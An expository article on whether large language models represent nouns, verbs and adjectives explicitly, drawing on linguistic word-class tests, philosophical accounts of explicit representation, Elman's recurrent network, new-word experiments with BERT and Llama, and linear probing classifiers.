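# Whether large language models represent nouns, verbs and adjectives explicitly or implicitly

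## What nouns, verbs and adjectives are, and what it would mean to represent them explicitly

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text. Its designers give it no grammar and no list of nouns, verbs and adjectives, yet it can write grammatical sentences and handle words that can be either a noun or a verb. Researchers have therefore asked whether language models represent parts of speech explicitly, as distinct things inside the network, or implicitly, only as a pattern that an observer can extract from the network's internal numbers.

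"Part of speech" (or "word class") has a fairly settled meaning in linguistics, although not the one most people learn at school. "Explicit" has several meanings, and an experiment that answers the question for one meaning may not answer it for another.

### How linguists sort words into classes

Inflection and position are better guides than meaning to whether a word is a noun, verb or adjective. Inflection is the set of forms a word can take, such as a plural in *-s* or a past tense in *-ed*. Position covers which words can stand next to it and what job it does in the sentence. The school definitions go by meaning: a noun names a person, place or thing, a verb names an action, and an adjective describes. eCampusOntario's *Lexical categories*, a chapter of an open linguistics textbook, gives the counterexamples "action" and "event", which are nouns even though they refer to doing and happening.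 Lancaster University's *More on word classes*, a page from a course on language and style, uses all three criteria but ranks meaning as the least reliable and function in the sentence as the most. Cambridge University Press' *Study Guide* (2024) to the textbook *How Languages Work* doesn't use meaning, and adds that the tests for a noun may differ between languages.

English has simple tests for each class. A noun can follow a determiner (a word such as "the" or "a"), can have an adjective before it, can be the subject or object of a verb, and usually has a plural. A verb can follow an auxiliary such as "can" or "will", can follow the "to" of the infinitive, and has a past tense and an *-ing* form. An adjective can stand between a determiner and a noun, as in "a happy event", can often follow "very", and may have a comparative and a superlative.

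None of these tests is enough on its own. "Very" goes with adverbs as well as adjectives. In "a stone wall", "stone" stands where an adjective would, but nobody says "a very stone wall". A word class is a set of behaviours that tend to occur together, and linguists still argue over whether every language has the same classes.

The word "walk" is a verb in "they walk to work" and a noun in "a long walk". Meaning hardly separates the two uses, since both are about going on foot. Inflection shows that "walked" is a form of the verb, but "walks" can be either the plural of the noun or the third-person form of the verb. Only the neighbouring words show that it is a noun in "two long walks" and a verb in "she walks home". Word class is therefore a property of an occurrence (one use of a word in a text) rather than of a word form (its spelling).

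Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are open classes, which means they readily gain new members. English speakers coined the verb "to fax", for example, and they have no trouble understanding the new adjective in "a booky sort of person", an example from Lancaster University. Determiners, conjunctions and pronouns are closed classes, which are small and rarely gain members.

To study this by computer, researchers need sentences in which people have marked each word with a tag for its class. The most widely used set of tags comes from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates sentences in many languages under one grammatical scheme. Its *Universal POS tags* lists 17 tags in three groups.

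| Group | Tags, with examples |
|---|---|
| Open classes | NOUN (cat, beauty), PROPN or proper noun (Regina, IBM), VERB (draw, go), ADJ (red, young), ADV (slowly, yesterday), INTJ or interjection (oh, hello) |
| Closed classes | ADP or preposition and postposition (in, by), AUX or auxiliary verb (can, are), CCONJ or coordinating conjunction (and, but), SCONJ or subordinating conjunction (whether, because), DET or determiner (a, this), NUM or numeral (two, hundred), PART or particle (not, the "to" of "to go"), PRON or pronoun (she, who) |
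| Other | PUNCT (punctuation), SYM (symbols such as $), X (anything else) |

A word's spelling often isn't enough to determine its tag. In *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give counts for two standard collections of English text, using an older and finer set of 45 tags. About 85 percent of word forms only ever have one tag, but the other 15 percent or so are very common words and make up 55 percent of the running text in one collection and 67 percent in the other. "Back" has six tags, including adjective in "a back seat", adverb in "back then", and verb in "senators back a bill".

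Tagging is easier than these figures make it look, because most ambiguous words have one tag that is much more likely than the others. A program that ignores the rest of the sentence and gives every word its most frequent tag labels about 92 percent of words correctly. The best taggers, and people, reach about 97 percent. Since the word form alone usually predicts the tag, anyone who finds tags inside a language model has to check whether the model represents word classes or only individual words.

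### A stored tag and a vector

In an older language-processing system, the parts of speech are easy to locate. A program called a tagger assigns one symbol to each word in a sentence. For Jurafsky and Martin's example "Janet will back the bill", the output is noun, auxiliary, verb, determiner, noun. The system stores these symbols in memory next to the words, and the next program, typically a parser that works out the structure of the sentence, takes them as input. A programmer can print the symbols or change them. If the programmer changes the third symbol to "noun", the parser will treat "back" as a noun when it builds the structure.

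A language model has no equivalent of this column of symbols. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and pieces of words if they are not. A large table assigns each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector for "walk" is the same in every sentence, so the noun and the verb start out alike.

The vectors then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has two parts (Budding, 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). The first part, attention, mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. Models that generate text from left to right use only the tokens before it, while some other models use tokens on both sides. The second part, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. A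 token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, a model that generates text turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

By the model's middle layers, "walk" has a different hidden state in "a long walk" than in "they walk". This is inevitable because attention mixes in information from different neighbouring words, and it isn't specific to grammar. The important question is whether this difference has anything in common with the difference between the noun and verb uses of "dance".

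A toy example with two numbers per vector shows what that could mean. The first column of vectors below is the simplest case. The other two columns show the same four occurrences with the numbers arranged differently.

| Occurrence | Simple | Rotated | Tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk, noun | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| walk, verb | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, −1) |
| dance, noun | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) |
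| dance, verb | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) | (−1, 1) |

In the simple column, the first number gives the word (2 for "walk", −1 for "dance") and the second gives the class (1 for a noun, −1 for a verb). The vector encodes the class even though no component is labelled "noun" and nothing in it is a symbol like a tag. Adding (0, −2) turns the noun into the verb for both words.

Researchers call a line through such a space a direction. To find where a vector lies along a direction, one multiplies each of the vector's numbers by the matching number of the direction and adds the results. With the direction (0, 1), the vector (2, −1) gives 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, which indicates a verb.

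The rotated column is the simple one turned by 45 degrees and stretched, so that each pair (*a*, *b*) becomes (*a* − *b*, *a* + *b*). Now neither number gives the class by itself. The first numbers are 1 and −2 for the nouns and 3 and 0 for the verbs, so no cut-off separates the two classes, and none separates them on the second numbers either. But the second number minus the first is 2 for both nouns and −2 for both verbs, so the class still lies along a direction, (−1, 1), which does not line up with either component.

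In the tangled column, the signs for "dance" are swapped. All four vectors are different, so they still determine the class. But a positive second number now means noun for "walk" and verb for "dance", so that number gives the class only once the word is known. No straight line separates the nouns from the verbs.

Hidden states in real models are far larger and never this clean, but the three columns differ in ways that matter to the question. Whether each one represents word class explicitly depends on which account of explicitness one adopts.

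### What philosophers have meant by "explicit"

The most demanding account of explicit representation goes with the view of the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols. For Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known defenders of that view, a system explicitly represents something when it contains a distinct physical unit that encodes it, and when that unit has its effects because of its form. The tagger's output meets both conditions, but Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, argues that little in a brain does. Steiner distinguishes local storage, in which each content has its own unit, from distributed storage, in which each content occupies a group of units. In superposed storage, the same units carry several contents at once. Fodor's symbols require something close to local storage, and neuroscientists have found no single neuron, or fixed group of neurons, that serves only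 one content. A hidden state is also a poor candidate for local storage, because its few thousand numbers have to carry everything the model has computed about a token.

Steiner's own definition still requires a distinct unit but relaxes the other requirements. A content is explicit at a given moment if a distinct structure is present whose function is to carry it. That structure may share parts with others, but it may not share all of them with one other structure, because then nothing would distinguish the two. The definition is hard to apply to the rotated column, where each of the two numbers helps to carry both the word and the class. If the parts of a vector are its components, the word and the class share all their parts, so the class is not explicit. If directions count as parts, the word and the class have distinct structures, at right angles to each other. Steiner writes about the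 human mind and has no reason to choose between these readings, but anyone who applies the definition to a language model has to.

A rival tradition judges explicitness by how easily a reader can access information, rather than by how it is stored. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with sentences containing the same information. They found that a diagram typically displays what a reader of the sentences would have to compute, sometimes with great effort. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh developed this idea into a general theory in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). "The cube root of 125" and "5" refer to the same number, but only the second gives it without further work. On this view, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, so the two expressions are almost equally explicit for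 someone who has memorised the cubes.

Kirsh began with four properties of printed words. They have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved to another context, their meaning is determinate, and a competent reader grasps it immediately. The last property is the most important in Kirsh's theory. Kirsh proposed defining "immediately" as in constant time, meaning that the reader can get the information in a fixed number of steps.

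The constant-time test excludes nearly every English sentence, because long or convoluted sentences take longer to understand. Yet printed sentences were supposed to be the clearest examples of explicit information. A definition that excludes them arguably differs from what people ordinarily mean by "explicit", and it is not obvious that the ordinary meaning is confused enough to need replacing.

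Steiner objects to the access view for a different reason. Ease of access depends partly on the reader, and using it as the test makes it harder to distinguish what a system could retrieve from what it has retrieved. That distinction is worth keeping for language models. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, somehow contain the fact that "walk" has two uses. The hidden state for one occurrence of the word specifies which use it is, and only the hidden state corresponds to a tag.

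Even so, Kirsh's idea applies better to neural networks than to English prose, because the weighted sum is a natural unit for measuring how immediately information is available in a network. The calculations in a layer are built on weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, and one weighted sum gives the position along a direction. That is enough to read off the class in the simple and rotated columns, but not in the tangled column.

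Both traditions assume that some state in the system carries the information. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) deals with cases in which no state does. It starts with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a chess program designer who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early".

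Cummins describes several ways a chess program can come to bring its queen out early. It might consider its weaker pieces first and look for aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it often finds no acceptable move until it reaches the queen. Or it might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit by drawing the queen out, so the pattern comes partly from the opponents' play. Or the program might contain and execute an instruction to deploy the queen early. Even then, Cummins argues, it does not represent the rule, any more than a rubber band represents the rule that it should stretch when pulled. To represent a rule, a system must have it available for reasoning and open to revision.

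Grammatical output doesn't prove that a model represents word classes explicitly. A program could record, for each word separately, every word that has come before or after it in a large collection of text. It would then put "cat" after "the" and "go" after "will". A linguist could work out from its records which words are nouns, but nothing in the program would group "cat" with "mango", so the category would exist only in the linguist's analysis.

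In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed an account of tacit knowledge, which falls between storing a rule and merely behaving correctly. Its central requirement is that one mechanism, a "causal common factor", produces outputs with something in common from inputs with something in common. Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, altering one leaves the others unchanged, but if one mechanism handles everything about the Eiffel Tower, altering that mechanism changes all the answers about the tower together. Networks of the two kinds may behave identically until someone intervenes, so experiments can test Davies's distinction.

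Davies argued that neural networks with distributed storage could not have tacit knowledge, because their representations shift with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", so no fixed property could send every mention of coffee through the same mechanism. Budding replies that the theory doesn't require identical patterns. Language models place similar inputs close together in their vector space, and closeness can be enough to activate the same mechanism. As evidence, Budding cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to paraphrases and related statements.

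That evidence concerns facts, so applying the argument to grammar takes some care. Budding attributes much of the grouping of similar inputs to the embedding layer, the table of starting vectors. That table can't distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb, because they share an entry. Any common factor for nouns would therefore have to depend on what later layers compute from the context. The same requirement still applies to grammar, where one mechanism would have to handle "walk", "dance" and "fax" alike whenever they occur as nouns, rather than a separate mechanism for each.

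Budding also notes an ambiguity in the contrast between tacit and explicit. Suppose a network has learned the rule that verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers can locate the rule, but only with special tools. The rule is tacit in one sense, because nobody can read it directly from the network, and explicit in another, because it is a definite structure that can be described. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this network and still disagree about whether to call the rule tacit or explicit.

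Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) avoid that sort of dispute in *Use and usability* by separating four things that people conflate when they talk about representation: whether a state carries information about something, whether that information is useful for what the system does, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it.

Any state that varies reliably with something carries information about it, as a heart rate does about excitement. By this standard a plain text file already represents parts of speech, since a linguist can work them out from it. Processing the text further can't add to that information and may lose some of it, but it can change the format. The signals that leave the retina, for example, carry the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes many more stages of processing to unravel. Neuroscientists often reserve the word "explicit"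 for information that can be extracted in one simple step, which in practice usually means a weighted sum.

Baker and colleagues emphasize that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on what the system does. Suppose the layer after the toy vectors multiplies the first number in the simple column by 1 and the second by 0. An observer can still read the class from the vectors without error, but the class has no effect on anything the model computes afterwards. Testing whether a language model uses a state therefore requires changing the state and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

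### Five senses of "explicit"

Together, these accounts provide a list of properties that a word class inside a language model might have or lack. They do not combine into a single definition, and Baker and colleagues deny that the stricter notions of representation are more correct than the looser ones.

1. The category extends to new words. A system that treats "cat" and "mango" alike as nouns also treats a newly coined noun that way, including in contexts where it has never met the word.
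2. A simple rule can read the category. A weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with a cut-off, is enough to tell nouns from verbs.
3. The category has a unit of its own. Some identifiable part of the system, such as a single component of the vector, is active for that category and for nothing else.
4. The category is separable from the particular word. Whatever distinguishes "walk" the noun from "walk" the verb also distinguishes the two uses of "dance".
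5. The model uses the category. If one changes the part of the hidden state that carries it, the model's predictions change as they should for a word of a different class.

The second property is neuroscientists' version of Kirsh's immediacy, and the third is what remains of the stored symbol. The fourth corresponds to Kirsh's observation that a printed word keeps its meaning when it moves. Likewise, the symbol "noun" stays the same whichever word it stands beside. The first and fifth are based on Davies's common factor, since a new noun can enter a mechanism that nouns share, and an experimenter can disturb it. Merely carrying information is not on the list because the raw text already does that.

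A tag in an older system has all five properties. The tagger labels new words with the same set of symbols it uses for other words, each symbol has its own place in memory, anyone can read it, and the parser depends on it. While language processing worked this way, there was little reason to distinguish the meanings of "explicit".

A neural network can have almost any combination of these properties. The rotated column has the second and fourth without the third, at least if a unit has to be a component. The tangled column lacks the second and fourth, but it might still have the fifth, because a later layer could untangle it and use the class. A simple rule can also predict tags when the vectors contain no category. If every word form has its own component, a weighted sum that counts "cat", "mango" and "algorithm" towards noun will reproduce the most frequent tag of each word. That would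 be about 92 percent accurate on English text, but it would fail on words it had not seen. So a high score from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict tags from hidden states, does not by itself establish the first or fourth property.

The five also require different kinds of experiment. Testing for reading, units and separability requires access to the hidden states, and testing for use requires changing them. Only extension to new words can be tested without access to the hidden states, by giving a network a new word and observing where the network then uses it.

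## How networks learn word classes from word order and apply them to new words

Word order provides evidence about word classes. After "the", an English speaker is far more likely to use a noun or an adjective than a verb, so a network that treats nouns alike will predict text better than one that treats words at random. But a network could predict text just as well by learning separately where each word tends to appear. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining how a network arranges words internally, testing it on new words, and tracking what it learns first.

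### Elman's network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in very simple sentences. Recurrent networks predate transformers, and this one read one word at a time without attention. It had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. After each word, the network copied its hidden units' values to 150 "context" units, which fed back into the hidden units along with the next word. The hidden vector for a word therefore depended on both the word and what had come before it.

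A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. The text had no determiners, grammatical endings or breaks between sentences. Each word's input code was a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in that word's own position and 0 everywhere else (two positions were spare). All the codes are equally far apart, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "smash", and the codes contain no information about word class.

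Elman trained the network on six passes through the text. It could never predict the next word perfectly, because several words can follow "woman", so he compared its output with how often each possible word came next after the same sentence opening. He measured the similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The average was 0.916, so the network's output was close to the actual frequencies.

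Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through again and saved the hidden vector for every occurrence of every word, about 27,000 vectors in all. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words into one vector of 150 numbers. A clustering program joined the words with the closest vectors, then joined the resulting groups, until all the words belonged to one tree.

The main division in the tree was between nouns and verbs. The verbs split into those that require an object, those that never take one and those that can appear with or without one. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included a group of breakable things and a group of foods. All of these groups came from how the words were used in the sentences. For example, the large animals formed a group because the program generated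 sentences in which dragons and monsters smashed things and ate people, but none in which cats and mice did.

Elman described this hierarchy as "soft" and implicit. Categories were regions of the vector space, and broader categories were larger regions. Some regions were far apart, while others had no sharp boundary between them. A single hidden unit might mean nothing on its own, so the network had nothing like a stored tag. It also had no information about what the words referred to, and the psychologist Jay McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

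### Would the clusters appear without learning?

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averaging alone could produce the tree. If a network's hidden vector recorded only the previous word, "cat" after "chase" and "mouse" after "chase" would have the same vector. The average for "cat" would then be close to the average for "mouse", since both follow much the same words, while the average for "chase" would differ because "chase" follows nouns. Clustering these averages would separate nouns from verbs even though the network had learned nothing.

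Real untrained networks come close to this. *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, showed that when a recurrent network starts with small random weights, as is usual, its hidden vectors form meaningful clusters before any training. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén describe the arrangement as suffix-based, meaning that sequences with the same ending have vectors that are close together.

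Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual occurrences. In the imaginary network, "cat" after "chase" would end up beside "mouse" after "chase" rather than beside "cat" after "see". Elman clustered all the vectors without averaging and got the same tree, except that each word's branch now divided into its individual occurrences. No occurrence fell on another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and "girl" showed the same pattern.

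That disposes of the imaginary network, but I would not say it disposes of the objection.

Each word also has its own input code, which may be enough to group the vectors for that word's occurrences even when the network's weights are random. Shared contexts could still bring the groups for different nouns closer together. The direct control would be to cluster the same network's vectors before training, but Elman reported no such comparison.

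Later work avoids the problem by clustering words' starting vectors, which are random before training and involve no averaging over contexts, so any grouping has to come from learning. Qin, Wang and Lake (2024), in *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, trained recurrent networks and small transformers on transcripts of speech to one child, repeating this for three children with 210,000 to 240,000 words of text each. When they plotted the starting vectors after training, nouns and verbs formed two large, separate clusters, and adjectives and adverbs mostly clustered together.

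Qin and colleagues also removed a noun or verb from sentences the models had not trained on and checked which class the models predicted for the gap. Accuracy was 93.7 to 98.1 percent across the three children's data, compared with 61 to 65 percent for always answering "verb". Elman's basic result therefore holds for real speech and for transformers, although these models were tiny, with at most 27 million weights.

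Word order matters more for some word classes than for others. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* compares models trained on intact text with models trained on damaged text.

In this 2025 work, shuffling the words harmed verb learning more than replacing some of them did. Replacement was more harmful for nouns, so the words around a noun seem to matter more than word order.

### Why prediction produces classes

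In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) give a mathematical account of why predicting the next word should produce such groups. The account starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. A cell contains a 1 if the word follows that context in the training text. Here is a small made-up example.

| | the | a | will | can | the purring | the barking |
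|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| go | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to subtract each column's average from its entries. In the first four columns the 1s and 0s become ½ and −½, and in the last two they become ¾ and −¼. Singular value decomposition then breaks the table into a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a score for every word and every context, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. This table contains two patterns. The larger has a singular value of about 2.12, with equal positive scores for "cat" and "dog" and equal negative scores for "go" and "eat". The smaller has a singular value of 1 and separates "cat" from "dog", with scores of zero for the verbs.

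Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training pushes a network's word vectors towards these patterns, although the network never constructs the table. The contrast between nouns and verbs becomes a direction in the vector space because nouns share contexts. In a simplified version of training, the time a pattern takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value. The miniature network would therefore separate nouns from verbs in a little under half the time it would need to separate "cat" from "dog".

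Patterns are harder to interpret in real text. In a sample of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from a collection of simple stories, individual patterns did not match classes that a person would recognise. However, words with the same combination of plus and minus signs on the first few patterns did form recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs and prepositions. The derivation also assumes that vectors have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, but real models' vectors usually have far fewer. It explains how broad classes could arise from prediction, but it does not prove that large models learn them this way.

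### Giving a network a new word

Elman also made a new set of 10,000 sentences with an invented word, "zog", wherever "man" could have occurred. The trained network read them with learning switched off, and the average vector for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. If the code for "zog" used one of the spare positions, training had never adjusted the connections leading from that position, so the preceding words must have determined where "zog" fell in the tree. The network's state before a word arrives evidently narrows down what kind of word it will be.

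But "zog" took over all of the contexts of "man", so the network never had to infer from one context that the word could appear in another. People do this easily. Someone who hears "I saw a blick" can then say "the blick jumped". *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (Kim and Smolensky, 2021) gave the same problem to BERT-large, a transformer from 2018 that predicts missing words from the words on both sides. Its vocabulary includes about a thousand unused tokens, whose vectors still have their random starting values.

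Two of these tokens served as new words. Each appeared in one sentence that made its class clear, such as "A ___ needs two people" for a noun and "She ___ at the group" for a verb. Kim and Smolensky trained BERT on both sentences, updating only the vectors of the two new tokens. They then tested it on other sentences with a gap, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", where the new verb should get a higher probability than the new noun.

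This design uses no probe, so a good score cannot come from a separate classifier. BERT fills a gap by comparing a vector computed from the context with the vector of each word in its vocabulary. Because its weights are frozen, BERT can place a new noun correctly in unfamiliar sentences only if the vectors it computes for noun contexts already have something in common that the new noun's vector can match.

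BERT scored above the 50 percent chance level for all six pairs of classes, with 88.1 percent for noun against verb but only 67.3 percent for noun against adverb. It learned slowly, taking an average of 51 passes through the two training sentences even at a very high learning rate, while a person often needs to hear a word only once.

Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars*, tracked the new words' vectors during this training. They reduced BERT's word vectors to two dimensions, keeping the directions along which the vectors vary most, and plotted 500 known, unambiguous words from each class. Each new word's vector moved towards the known members of its class, wherever it started.

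They then gave BERT new words without training them, 20 for each class. To make these, they picked random points from the region that the class occupies in the two-dimensional plot and converted them into full-sized vectors. On the same test sentences, accuracy was 0.81 for noun against verb, 0.80 for noun against adjective and 0.70 for adjective against verb. Being in the right region was often enough to make a word behave like a member of the class.

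| Pair of classes | Vector trained on one sentence (Kim and Smolensky) | Vector placed in the region, no training (Misra and Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Noun, adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Verb, adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Verb, adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective, adverb | 71.2% | 93% |
| Noun, adverb | 67.3% | 89% |

The three pairs that include adverbs have the lowest scores in the first column of results and the highest in the second. BERT evidently has a suitable region for adverbs, so it probably did poorly with them in the first experiment because that region is hard to reach from a single sentence.

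Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on Llama-3 8B, a newer model than BERT, from 2024, with 8 billion weights. Without changing the weights, they gave the model a prompt containing one example of a made-up word, "dax", and then a test sentence. The model was correct if it gave the test sentence a higher probability after an example of the matching class than after one of the other class. It was correct 64 percent of the time.

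Wang and colleagues then trained the model to learn words from examples. They adjusted only the vectors for two special tokens, one that stands for the new word and one that separates the sentences, and accuracy rose to 83 percent. Because the rest of the model was unchanged, it must already have had most of what it needed for the task. The lower score before training may be partly due to the word "dax" itself, since a model can infer a meaning from the spelling of a made-up word.

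Recent commercial models can sort new words into much finer classes. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The models correctly sorted 90 to 100 percent of invented adjectives into ordinary ones and ones like "asleep", which English speakers rarely put before a noun. They also used example sentences to sort invented verbs into verbs of transfer and verbs of motion, and made no mistakes. Each group had only 20 words, and sorting a word on request is not the same as using it. Even so, the slow learning seen in BERT does not indicate what current models can do.

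### Abstraction or stored examples

Kim and Smolensky did not conclude that BERT has abstract categories. A model could pass their test by analogy with a single familiar word. If the vector for "blick" happened to end up next to the vector for "cake", the model would predict "blick" in the same places as "cake" without using the category "noun".

Researchers have long had a similar dispute about whether children form abstract categories and apply grammatical rules to them, or store examples ("exemplars") and deal with a new expression by comparing it with the most similar ones in memory. In 2020, the psychologist Ben Ambridge defended a radical version of the exemplar account, arguing that learners need no stored abstractions.

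Misra and Kim take a middle position, in which BERT's weights hold a compressed summary of its training examples and the regions for word classes are a product of that compression. BERT doesn't store its training sentences one by one, and nobody gave it explicit categories. Misra and Kim's second experiment makes it less likely that BERT relies on analogy with one particular word, because randomly chosen points worked too. It is also roughly the test that Kim and Smolensky had proposed, which was to look for a whole subspace of vectors that succeed rather than a single point. But the experiment can't distinguish belonging to a category from being similar to most of its members, so a defender of exemplars can reply that a point in the middle of 500 nouns is similar to a great many nouns.

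### Which comes first in training

The two accounts do seem to differ about the order of learning. If learners build categories from stored examples, they should know the peculiarities of individual words before they know the class, whereas the order should be reversed if abstraction comes first. Researchers can't watch this happen inside a child, but they can save copies of a language model throughout its training.

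Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, did this with 450 saved copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 design. They studied classes of verbs, so their results bear only indirectly on nouns and verbs. One comparison was between verbs like "give" and "sell", where "to" usually introduces a recipient, and verbs like "go" and "walk", where it introduces a place. A second comparison used two classes that take "with", one including "speak" and "meet" and the other "spray" and "load".

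For each verb, they averaged the model's probabilities for the next word after phrases like "gave it to the". They compared verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these distributions:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]

*H* is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The divergence is 0 when two verbs lead to identical predictions and reaches its maximum, about 0.693, when the predictions have no words in common. A class has emerged when its verbs reliably diverge less from each other than from verbs in the other class. Growing divergence between verbs in the same class indicates that the network is learning about individual verbs.

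The giving and motion verbs separated into classes about 50 training steps before verbs within the same class began to diverge. For the two classes that involve "with", both changes began together. For comparison, Jian and Manning built a simple learner that only counts which words occur with each verb. In that learner, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes. They concluded that abstraction drives learning in GPT-2.

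Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that the order doesn't support this conclusion. They simulated learners that are pure memorisers. Each verb has its own record of the words seen with it, no information passes between verbs, and nothing represents a class. If a word has occurred *c* times in *n* observations of a verb, and the vocabulary has *V* words, the learner's estimate of its probability is

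(*c* + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*)

The number *k* controls how strongly the learner keeps its initial assumption that all words are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, as in the simulations, each word starts with a probability of 0.001. After the learner sees a verb once, the probability of the word that followed it rises to about 0.5 if *k* = 0.001, but only to about 0.002 if *k* = 1.

A learner with a low *k* therefore overreacts to the first few words it sees, so two verbs of the same class soon look very different. With *k* at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs emerged before differences between classes in about 98 to 99 percent of runs. At 0.5, the two orders were equally common. At 1, class differences emerged first in 70 percent of runs and individual differences in 17 percent, with ties or no clear result in the rest. The memoriser used no more abstraction at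 the highest *k* than at the lowest.

Part of the explanation is that the two events are measured differently. The test for a class compares distances with each other, so it can detect a tiny difference as long as it is consistent. The test for individual verbs requires the average divergence between verbs in the same class to exceed a fixed threshold of 0.01. In a cautious learner, all the divergences are tiny at first, so the learner passes the class test before it reaches that threshold. Jian and Manning's counting learner used a *k* of 0.5, but with a different vocabulary and real text, so this value can't be compared directly with those in the simulations.

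This is a new form of Plate's objection to Elman, since a pattern that looks like learned categories turns up in a system that has none. The simulations show that the order of learning alone isn't enough to infer learned categories. They don't show that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that they do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory gives a reason why a network that shares its weights between words might learn broad classes first, which a set of separate records doesn't do.

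The new-word experiments are stronger evidence on this point. A model that only memorised would have one fact about a verb it had seen once, and could not use what it had recorded about other verbs. BERT and Llama perform better than such a model would, so they must share information between words. But a system that looked up similar words would also share information, so either categories or analogy could explain the results.

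Houghton and Kapatsinski suspect that the choice may not be real. Part of what distinguishes "give" is what it shares with "sell", so learning about the verb already involves learning about its class, and a network that spreads both over the same numbers may have no boundary between them. That is possible but doesn't follow from the spreading, since a weighted sum could still read the class from the rotated toy vectors. Behaviour alone can't show whether real hidden states allow the same, for instance by letting researchers split "walk" into a part for the word and a part for the class.

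## Reading parts of speech from hidden states with trained classifiers

The usual way to look for word classes inside a language model is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the part-of-speech tag of one occurrence of a word from its hidden state. Researchers have probed for part of speech more than for any other property. The review behind *Holmes*, a benchmark of linguistic competence, covered more than 200 probing tasks and 150 models, and part of speech was the only task tested on more than a fifth of the models.

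Good probes identify the part of speech of English words correctly about 97 percent of the time, matching the best taggers. Researchers have found it much harder to agree on how much of that accuracy comes from the language model and how much from the probe.

### How to train a probe

Researchers start with sentences that people have already tagged by part of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used about 40,000 English sentences, or roughly 950,000 words, labeled with 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang ran the sentences through ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks that read in both directions, and saved the hidden states, each a list of 1,024 numbers. ELMo's weights stay frozen, so training the classifier cannot change the hidden states.

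The simplest probe is a linear one:

softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state. *A* is a table with one row for each of the 45 tags, and each row is a direction made up of 1,024 numbers. Multiplying *A* by *h* gives a weighted sum for each tag, and adding that tag's constant from *b* gives its score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all 45. Training gradually adjusts *A* and *b* to give the correct tags higher probabilities. The researcher then runs the probe on sentences not used in training and counts how often its most probable tag is correct.

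A classifier for the rotated toy vectors from the first section needs only two rows of weights, (−1, 1) for noun and (1, −1) for verb, with both constants at zero. The noun "walk" was (1, 3), so its noun score is −1 + 3 = 2 and its verb score is 1 − 3 = −2. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.98 for noun and 0.02 for verb.

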